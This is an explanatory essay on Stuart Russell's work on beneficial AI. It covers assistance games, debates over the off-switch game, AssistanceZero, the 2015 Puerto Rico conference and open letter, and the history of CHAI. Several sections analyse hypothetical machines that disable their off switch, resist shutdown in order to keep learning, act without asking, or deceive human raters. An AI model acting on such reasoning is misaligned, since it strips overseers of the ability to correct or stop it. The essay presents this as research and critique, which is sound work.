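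Russell lists further problems that he hasn't solved. Different people want different things, and some want to harm others. Preferences also change, so a machine has to choose between what a person wants in 2022 and what the same person will want in 2035. It might even make its job easier by gradually changing what people want.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a small assistance game to find out when a machine gains by letting a person switch it off. The machine has a possible action to take and moves first. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

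Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the person always judges correctly, the choices look like this:

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

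Waiting beats acting by 4, the expected loss that the person prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is rational and knows what she wants, the machine never does worse by waiting. It does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, but even at 95% confidence, waiting yields 9.5 and acting yields 9.

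Real people make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability p, waiting yields 10p − 4, so it beats acting only when p is above 0.6. If the machine is 95% confident and p is 0.8, acting yields 9 and waiting only 7.5, so the machine goes ahead without asking. With equal stakes on both sides, the machine defers only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. This result offers little reassurance about machines that are better than people at nearly everything.

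Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this and didn't think that a machine should always defer. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Their model of human error was also more optimistic than a fixed p, because it assumed that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake and so would still catch most of the disasters.

But the benefit of asking first can be very small. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) adapts an example from *Human Compatible* in which Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. In one version, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice yields 40.5. If Alice's answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, because he mishears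 her or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better not to ask.

Designers could make the machine less sure of itself, so that it defers more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They expected oversight to become harder to maintain as machines face more complicated decisions. Companies that sell these machines would presumably also notice that customers prefer the ones that ask less often.

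### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that their game has an important limitation, because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Yudkowsky's best-known objection is about this possibility. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, a machine is unsure which of three utility functions is right. It starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that the first was wrong and that people, who know which of the others is right, will do better without it, so it lets them switch it off. But it would do better to prevent the shutdown, study people until it has nothing left to learn, and then pursue whatever it has concluded they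 want. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

For example, in the off-switch game with p at 0.8 and the original odds, waiting for the person yields 4. If the machine could instead study the person until its own judgement was right 95% of the time, that would yield 5.5, so it would disable the switch and start studying.

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2022, and the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) quotes both. Russell thought the objection misunderstood the proposal. He said the objection describes a machine that is completely certain of something terrible, which can happen only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. He also asked what was wrong with a machine that keeps observing, if its observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If there is any risk of harm, the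 machine has a reason to ask permission again.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop listening before it is certain. It stops when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks this average will be far from what people value for any learning rule that people currently know how to write down.

Both can be right because they assume different things. If the machine learns in a sound way, it is right to resist, and the person gets 5.5 instead of 4. If it doesn't, it will resist just as confidently, and the person may get something dreadful. The post's author reaches much the same conclusion, that the disagreement is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct.

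Russell's position on small errors in a machine's utility function is weaker than he makes it sound. He told the blog that if the function was 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. But by "0.1% off" he meant that the outcome would be nearly as good, which assumes what is in doubt. He also argues that leaving out even a small variable can ruin everything when a powerful machine optimises the rest. In the Edge piece he had conceded that nobody yet understood how far greater capability makes small errors in alignment more dangerous.

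Still, Russell had a good answer to another complaint in the post, that learning human values only moves the problem, since somebody still has to write the rule for learning them. He compared writing that rule to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do it in their head, but people can write an algorithm and prove it correct, and no one would call that useless. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but denied that this makes a machine with the wrong rule any easier to switch off.

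### Faulty machines and private knowledge

Ryan Carey, whose work Yudkowsky's institute funded, showed that a small chance of a programming error can break the off-switch result. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. A machine that works properly will follow her instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the machine treats the risky option as worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person says can change its choice. She therefore ends up with −50 in 5% of all cases, which is enough to make her lose on average, whatever she does.

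Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no more reason to obey an order to shut down than any other order. If the programmers instead build in a rule that the machine always obeys shutdown orders, the person can secure an average of 0.9. Even then, a faulty machine will avoid situations where the switch works if it can. Carey suggested a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, together with a machine that has no incentive to remove it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within Russell's framework, so he was calling for an extra safeguard more than rejecting the framework.

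Russell's group had already proposed a partial answer. In 2017 he, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan suggested that a robot should begin by obeying while it checks whether its model of the person predicts her orders. If the model predicts them badly, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Carey replied that this fails if the robot's model of the world is wrong too. A robot that can't tell two actions apart will count its predictions of her orders as perfect, even while it does the wrong one.

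Russell's broader answer is that the machine should never rule anything out, but Carey argues that reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. Neth adds that even exact updating on evidence is too hard to compute in general, so real machines will approximate. A machine that recognises it might update badly can sometimes have a reason to turn down free information, including information about what people want.

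Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found a problem that doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. Russell is one of the authors, so this counts as his own group testing its ideas. They drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The code for the job is either legacy or modern, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs:

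| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for permission, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives them an average of 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, their average rises to 1.75. So a perfectly helpful machine will sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational person, and this leaves her better off on average.

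Talking can solve this problem if the machine can tell the person everything it has seen, because she can then safely make all the decisions. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can make the machine defer to her less, and so can giving her more information. If the machine has seen everything she has seen, it has no reason to defer to her at all.

These objections arise because the machine in Russell's proposal has no separate duty to obey. It defers to people because it expects deferring to serve them better, and only as long as it expects that. An off switch that works even when the machine is wrong about this requires something more, such as Carey's module. The off-switch game shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction without being programmed to obey, but not that it will still have that reason when it knows more than the people correcting it.

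### From toy games to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals on a small grid. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, went much further in *AssistanceZero*. They built a game based on Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Each cell in the 11 by 10 by 10 grid can hold one of ten types of block (counting air), so there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

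They first tried PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error, but it failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build next to nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but they warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself, a small example of the problem that assistance games are supposed to solve.

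Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of moves, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go, and picks one that looks good given those predictions. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved the person only four actions.

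The assistant also worked with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work on problems far bigger than paperclips and staples. It is much weaker evidence that they can keep AI under control, because a house plan is a precise goal that doesn't change, the assistant isn't more capable than the people it helps, and the experiment doesn't test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off.

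### Why language models learn from human feedback instead

Most developers of large language models use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first model to score well by that prediction. This partly resembles Russell's proposal, because the developers infer what people want from evidence instead of trying to write it all down. But the language model then optimises the score as if it were the real goal, which is close to the standard model with a learned objective.

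Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the people who compare a model's answers can be fooled, so training may reward the model for deceiving them. And because these people usually judge one answer at a time, the model has little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on what the person really wants, so the model gains nothing by fooling her.

Developers still have practical reasons for choosing human feedback. In an assistance game, the AI must plan while uncertain about the goal, which is very hard to compute, and it needs a good model of how people will respond. Laidlaw and colleagues had to record real people building houses to get such a model, because simulated people who pursued the goal as well as they could behaved quite unlike real ones. Human feedback requires neither this planning nor this model. It also suits deep learning, where training adjusts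 a network until it scores well on some measure. As noted in the Astral Codex Ten post, that process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about the objective.

Russell replied that this is a problem only for deep learning systems, and that future AI might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. In *If We Succeed* he thought the field would probably swing back towards logic and probability within a decade. So far it hasn't. Three years later, Laidlaw and colleagues still described large-scale pretraining followed by human feedback as the dominant way to train general assistants.

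They also sketch how assistance games could be used with language models. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would have to work out the task over several messages, and another model would judge whether it had succeeded. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions and to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed. But the judge or the tests would stand in for what people want, so the objective would again be missing anything the judge or the tests left out.

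## How did he take the case to AI researchers?

By February 2014 Russell had a plan for getting his field to study the problem. He told GiveWell that the key obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, and that the best way to create one might be to send about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two. They would probably need a few more years to publish the framework and get some useful results. Then government funders, such as the National Science Foundation or the US military's research agency DARPA, might pay for a full research programme. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that either would pay earlier.

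A framework would have addressed some of the reasons Russell gave for his colleagues' silence, by making the topic look more serious and the time spent on it easier to justify. It would have done little to persuade researchers who took any talk of risk as an attack on AI. With them, Russell appealed to self-interest. He said advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, but nobody would get them if people deployed it recklessly, because society will tolerate such a technology only if it seems safe, as with nuclear power.

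Events then moved much faster than he had expected, and in a different order. The retreat took place ten months later, with nearly eighty people instead of a dozen. Ten days after it ended, a private donor put up $10 million. The technical framework, the assistance game, came last, in 2016.

### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, held the conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Russell helped to organise it, along with Norvig, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of IJCAI. Of the four people Russell had suggested GiveWell talk to, Horvitz, Selman and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London were also on the organising committee, and Bostrom gave a talk. The conference therefore brought together much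 the same people, though it may not have grown out of Russell's plan.

The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared without permission. They gave most of the programme to jobs, the law and the prospects for human-level AI, so researchers who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still come for other topics, such as who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. Only the Sunday afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt solely with superintelligence. Yudkowsky, whom many researchers would have considered fringe, sat on its panel beside Shane Legg of DeepMind.

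In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky, wrote that he had arrived expecting to argue with people who saw no serious risk, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Soares was hardly neutral, since he was writing the day before his institute began its summer fundraiser, and the consensus he describes is vague enough to include people who disagreed about nearly everything else. The privacy rule also makes it hard to know what the doubters said.

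### The talk

Russell spoke on the first morning. His slides, published as *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, follow the same line of argument as his 2013 Beijing slides, but in a friendlier tone. Both sets open by asking why researchers do AI. In Beijing his answer was that more intelligence is better. He now added that researchers want to understand human intelligence and magnify the benefits it brings. He had warned in Beijing that success might be the last event in human history, and now said it was important that it not be.

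Before making his own argument, he corrected five misconceptions. He quoted a prediction from the *Harvard Business Review* that by 2025 machines would have a higher IQ than 90% of Americans. He answered that machines don't have an IQ, because they get better at particular things and general intelligence comes later. He also rejected the ideas that machine intelligence follows Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, and that superintelligence is imminent, which few AI researchers believed.

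These all exaggerate how fast AI was advancing, and AI researchers were probably glad to see someone correct them. The other two misconceptions, that a dangerous machine would need an army of robots and that it would have to turn malevolent, come from science fiction. An internet connection would be enough, since a machine could change the world with words, as people do, and it would only need to make competent decisions. Russell had now agreed with his colleagues about most of what they disliked in the popular debate. He presented the remaining argument, about misaligned objectives, to them as a technical problem.

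He then went through some possible solutions, such as sealing the machine off from the world, letting it only answer questions, or asking a superintelligent program to check whether the design for a superintelligent agent was safe before anyone built the agent. The last would help only if checking an agent that makes decisions of a certain quality is easier than making decisions of that quality, which he left open. In the slides, he also mentioned "cooperative" inverse reinforcement learning, more than a year before the paper that defined it. So Russell already had the beginnings of the framework he had told GiveWell was missing, but only a few lines of it.

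The last part of the talk answers four things that AI researchers tend to say about the problem.

**"It'll never happen."** Russell told the story of Rutherford and Szilard again. He added that commercial and military momentum would only grow, so the control problem would be easier to solve the sooner people started. A research community needs time to develop standards, and a global system of regulation, if it turned out to be necessary, would take even longer.

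Russell put the objection "It's too late to stop it" on a slide with no written answer. It was awkward for him because he had just described an "industry arms race" in which small improvements are worth billions once a technology becomes good enough to use.

**"You can't control research."** Biologists had controlled theirs at Asilomar in 1975, and Russell credited them with a pervasive culture of thinking about risks. He also noted that the Food and Drug Administration made industry comply with a ban on altering the human germline (making genetic changes that people pass on to their children). So the example supports regulation at least as well as it supports persuading scientists.

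**"You're just Luddites!"** Russell said he wanted AI research to continue, with researchers treating safety as part of their own job, as fusion researchers treat containment. He called this common sense, not the ethics of AI. He had already taken this line in Beijing, where Bryson recalled that she would have called the panel's topic AI ethics, but he resisted the label. Calling it ethics could let researchers leave it to someone else, whereas making sure a machine works properly is part of their job.

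The comparison with fusion is the best part of the talk, but it is misleading in one way. Anyone who wants a working fusion reactor must solve containment, because the fuel has to be held together long enough to react. But an AI researcher can build and sell a very capable system without knowing how to control a more capable one.

Russell had a partial reply. He told Quanta Magazine that year that a domestic robot might find the fridge empty and the children hungry, and put the cat in the oven. After one or two such incidents, he said, nobody would buy the robots, so companies have a huge incentive to get human values right. This argument holds for mistakes that customers can see, but it is less comforting about the case that worried him most, a machine that behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction.

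He ended by saying that AI researchers might be "running blindfolded" towards the biggest event in history. If so, he thought, the field would have to fundamentally change how it defined itself.

### The open letter

Six days after the conference, the organisers published a much gentler document. Quanta Magazine reports that Russell drafted it and was the first to sign. Its full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. The signatories recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial", and summed this up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They added that there were concrete research directions to pursue at once.

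The letter doesn't use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and the closest it comes is "potential pitfalls". In his talk, Russell had called competition over small, valuable improvements an arms race, but the letter calls it a "virtuous cycle". The letter also recommends expanding the field rather than asking it to redefine itself, and cites the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009 as a precedent.

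More than 70 people had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). AAAI's magazine later printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with the earliest signatories listed in the order they signed. Russell was first, followed by Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and then Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the panel that reported "overall skepticism" six years earlier. Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, was fifth. The next ten included DeepMind's founders, Norvig, and the three best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky also signed.

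The number of signatures had reached nearly 7,000 by the time the magazine went to press, and it is now above 11,000. That total is a poor measure of support among AI researchers, because filmmakers, philosophers and health-care professionals signed too. The first few dozen names are much more impressive. For the first time, the heads of the field's main societies and the people leading its most successful branch had signed alongside the outsiders who had been worrying for years.

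The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers were willing to support work on safety publicly, but they give little reason to think the signers shared Russell's fears. Someone who expected superintelligence in five hundred years, or never, could have signed because they wanted self-driving cars to be safe. Etzioni was the fifteenth to sign, and he later argued against Russell in public without contradicting the letter.

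### The research priorities

A longer paper with the same title accompanied the letter. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed examples of the research they wanted. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute. Many people at the conference had commented on drafts of the paper.

They began with near-term questions. Some were economic and legal, such as how to forecast which jobs machines will take, or who is liable for accidents. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, they wrote, the manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The rest were questions for computer scientists, under four headings:

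| Heading | What the researcher asks |
|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? |
| Security | Can someone else tamper with it? |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I still fix it? |

Verification means proving that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements. A verified system can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Verification cannot detect this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

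Russell and his colleagues used the same four headings for the long term. Verification becomes harder when a system can rewrite itself, partly because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Roughly, a powerful formal system can't prove in the obvious way that another system like itself is reliable, so a machine may be unable to prove that its successor is. Validity becomes the problem of aligning a machine's values with people's. Control now includes designing machines that won't try to avoid being switched off. Because the headings are the same, a reader who accepts that vacuum cleaners and cars need this research has already accepted most of the case for doing it for superintelligence. MIRI noted with satisfaction that the paper cited MIRI's work extensively.

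Russell and colleagues acknowledged the field's scepticism and quoted the AAAI panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion. They replied that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of human-level AI was negligible, and that the chance didn't need to be high to justify precautions, just as people buy home insurance although their house probably won't burn down.

The insurance argument is sound for the modest investment they asked for, but it can't justify the fundamental change Russell had called for in his talk, because people can buy insurance without reorganising their lives. The comparison is also inexact. A homeowner knows roughly how often houses burn down, and the insurer has to pay if one does, whereas in 2015 nobody could reliably estimate the risk from AI or promise that the research would reduce it.

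In their conclusion, Russell and colleagues wrote that some people had called their concerns "anti-AI", and that "we vigorously contest this characterization". They argued that as AI becomes more capable, its potential impact grows, and researchers have a duty to make sure that the impact is good. This repeated the reply to the Luddite charge in more formal language. It answered an accusation about motives, which was what many of his colleagues seem to have minded, but not the more serious complaint that the research might be premature.

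### Elon Musk's money

On 15 January Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference and was the letter's 37th signatory, gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical work. Musk explained that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important, and that he agreed. He may have read rather more into the letter than some of its signatories meant, but Russell needed the money and had expected to wait years for a government to provide it.

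Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Dietterich got a grant to study how a learning system can tell that it faces a situation its designers never thought of. Rossi also won a grant, as did Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI, whose project was to get AI systems to explain their decisions. Other teams planned to study the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and how to keep superintelligent machines aligned with human values.

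Russell was also among the winners, with a project on how machines can learn what people value. Open Philanthropy, a funder that GiveWell had helped to create, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. In its review of the programme, it said it was impressed by the proposals overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than it had expected from the institute's early figures.

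The institute had also told finalists that projects costing less than $100,000 were more likely to win. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds, possibly because the grants were too small to be worth the trouble. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included little deep learning. The withdrawals may therefore have helped make the programme weakest in the part of the field that was advancing fastest, where Russell also had the least authority.

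The large number of applicants did not necessarily mean wide interest in superintelligence, since academics apply for grants and many of these projects would have made sense to people with no interest in the subject. But the programme removed one of the obstacles that Russell had described to GiveWell, because researchers could now work on safety without giving up their careers. Soares estimated that fewer than five people in the world had been working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. By July 2015 AAAI had held its first workshop on safety and ethics, two other major conferences were planning sessions on safety, and discussions had begun with the National Science Foundation about funding some of the work. Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel, had joined Russell as a research adviser to Yudkowsky's institute.

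### Ten years of lectures

Russell went on making the case to scientists after Puerto Rico. These are some of the main occasions, leaving out his TED talk and BBC Reith Lectures, which were for the general public:

| Date | Occasion | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2015 | American Physical Society, San Antonio | "The Future of (Artificial) Intelligence" |
| 15 May 2015 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | "The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence" |
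| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute conference, Asilomar | "Provably Beneficial AI" |
| February 2020 | AAAI, New York | "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" |
| 26 May 2020 | Turing Lecture, Alan Turing Institute | "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" |
| 30 August 2020 | European Conference on AI | "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" |
| 29 July 2022 | IJCAI award lecture, Vienna | "Artificial Intelligence: Some Thoughts?" |
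| 2 March 2025 | AAAI award lecture, Philadelphia | "Can AI Benefit Humanity?" |

The physicists had scheduled Russell's (2015) talk, *The Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, first in a session on whether AI was an existential risk or a boon to humanity. He was in San Antonio for less than 24 hours, and Quanta Magazine reported that the room was so full that people had to stand. In a public lecture in Cambridge, he was more direct than in the open letter. According to CSER's abstract, some in mainstream AI dismissed the concern, and Russell would argue that the field needed a "fundamental reorientation". Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, lists much the same contents for the lecture as for the Puerto Rico talk, including the misconceptions.

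First-hand accounts of how these audiences reacted are scarce and mostly friendly. The writer Calum Chace heard the Cambridge lecture and called it "clear and powerful" in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI reported in *Stuart Russell’s Recent Media Appearances* that more than 700 people attended the Turing Lecture, a record for the series, though attendance shows interest rather than agreement.

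Bryson's memories of the Beijing panel are more revealing because she recorded an argument. The discussion, which lasted about 45 minutes, was "intense but cordial". The panellists disagreed about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. One of the optimists said that disasters destroy only some group of people, not everyone, and Bryson answered that groups are getting bigger. Thrun was extremely optimistic and seemed to want people not to be afraid. These researchers were willing to discuss the question seriously, but some still thought Russell was wrong.

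By 2017 Russell could show AI researchers research as well as arguments. His slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) credited five collaborators, among them Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, with whom he had published the assistance game and the off-switch game. The plan he had described to GiveWell had now produced a mathematical framework, which he could ask colleagues to improve as well as asking them to worry.

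He also became blunter. He had kept the word "risk" out of the open letter, but at AAAI's 2020 conference he spoke about how not to destroy the world. In an interview with the Carnegie Council later that day, he said nobody had even a plausible story for how people could control more intelligent machines for ever. He thought the standard model had seemed safe only because machines had mostly stayed in the laboratory and been "pretty stupid". A chess program doesn't try to bribe the referee or hypnotise its opponent, for example, but a smarter one might.

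AAAI readily gave him a platform but was slower to act. He complained in the same interview that he and others had spent years trying to get the organization to take a position on autonomous weapons, even though its charter commits it to promoting the beneficial use of AI.

Russell's two award lectures came about for different reasons. IJCAI (2022) gave him its research excellence award for his older technical work, including the theory of bounded rationality and the combination of logic with probability. He used the lecture partly to defend that tradition and partly to argue that machines should be uncertain about their objectives, so his technical reputation had again got him an audience for that argument. AAAI (2025) gave him a $25,000 prize for the argument itself, citing his work on provably beneficial AI and "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety". An awards committee doesn't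 speak for every member, but in 2009 a panel of the same society had wanted to reassure the public.

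## What has the Center for Human-Compatible AI done?

In August 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. It could offer a supervisor, a salary and colleagues who took the control problem seriously to graduate students who became interested in it through his lectures. His much larger aim was to turn AI research as a whole towards provably beneficial systems. In its first ten years CHAI trained many researchers who went on to influential posts, but it has had far less success in getting the rest of the field to build AI the way Russell recommends.

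### The founding grant

The center's initial funding came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell had seven co-investigators: Pieter Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley; Joseph Halpern and Selman at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. The topics they might study included how machines could learn values from text and video, what to do about terms such as "health" and "death" that nobody can fully define, and how to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

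Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant was only $1.1 million a year. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million, spread over ten years, from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had plans for most of it. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the answer because competition for such grants is strong. It knew of no other funder likely to give CHAI substantial money soon, and it understood that Russell wouldn't announce a centre without some.

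Open Philanthropy expected a centre to make it much easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, discuss it and perhaps build a career on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within AI and machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff were studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new centres. Failed efforts may have included them just as often, so this is limited evidence that centres help.

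The case for choosing Russell was stronger. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and thought he communicated well and had a good reputation across the field. Berkeley staff reviewed this account before publication, so it was unlikely to include doubts about him. But it is hard to think of another researcher who had written a standard AI textbook and spent three years warning colleagues that their field might end in disaster.

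Andrew Critch's work shows how a university center could help get research from Yudkowsky's institute through peer review. Critch took leave from the institute to help launch CHAI and became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He had been studying two programs that can read each other's code. Each will cooperate if it can establish that the other will, but what the other does depends on what the first does, and so on without end. Researchers at the institute had conjectured that such programs could cooperate even with limited computing power, but they found it difficult to write this up rigorously enough for peer review. Critch developed a proof at the institute and got it through peer review at CHAI, according to Russell's (2020) *Progress Report*. A logic journal published it in 2019.

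### The forecast

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote down a prediction so that it could check its judgement later. It gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good.

Open Philanthropy has not added the result to its published account of the grant, but CHAI probably met the condition about reputation. By August 2018 its researchers had published at several of the field's most selective conferences, and the condition required only one favourable adviser. The spending condition was harder to meet. CHAI would have needed nearly $900,000 a year on top of the grant, at a time when it was still very small. Its assistant director had arrived only in October 2017, and Critch five months after her. CHAI probably spent less than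 $2 million, in which case the prediction failed, but a single failed forecast made at 50% is little evidence of poor judgment.

Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to renew its support in January 2021 and more than double it. The renewal was meant to expand CHAI's research and student training. It averages about $2.4 million a year, so CHAI's annual spending must have passed $2 million at some point if it spent the money on schedule. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024, so the original award may have been different.

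Smaller grants paid for particular needs. Some went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that Critch also helped to launch, which hires people and buys equipment for CHAI. The dates of the two largest renewals and supplements to Berkeley come from *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019), both by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants.

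| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Launching CHAI, over five years |
| After January 2019 | $705,000 | Machine-learning researchers and other support, through BERI |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| After November 2019 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster, through BERI |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
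| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Interns, through BERI |

These grants total about $20 million, or roughly $2 million a year over the decade. Other donors gave too, but unless they gave about twice as much as Open Philanthropy, CHAI never reached the $7 million a year that Russell had in mind.

### Papers and workshops

By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 25 PhD students and a staff of five. Its later growth is unclear because Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, repeated these numbers word for word but also wrote that CHAI had since added eight affiliates and eight graduate students.

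Russell didn't want his ideas to stay within what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences. Between July 2020 and December 2021 its researchers published 54 papers, including at least 25 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. Its student researchers published another 32 in the year to April 2023, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023).

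Many of these papers have little to do with keeping control of superhuman machines. The 25 conference papers include one on a test of general knowledge for language models and one on a method to help machines explore when they learn by trial and error. CHAI's publication lists also include work on how computers in a network can elect a leader and on diagnosing hepatitis B. Professors and postdocs bring their existing research with them when they join a centre, so the totals are a better measure of CHAI members' productivity than of progress on its mission.

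Some of the papers bear directly on Russell's argument. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a spotlight paper at NeurIPS in 2021, mathematically examines the claim that machines with very different objectives will tend to gather power, which Omohundro illustrated with a chess robot. In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student, and his colleagues showed that a machine can learn something about what people want without watching them act. For example, if a robot sees a garden path that bends around a flower bed, it can infer that somebody took the trouble to walk around the flowers, which gives it a reason not to trample them. Russell thought this explained why doing nothing is usually fairly safe, because the world already reflects the choices of the people who live in it.

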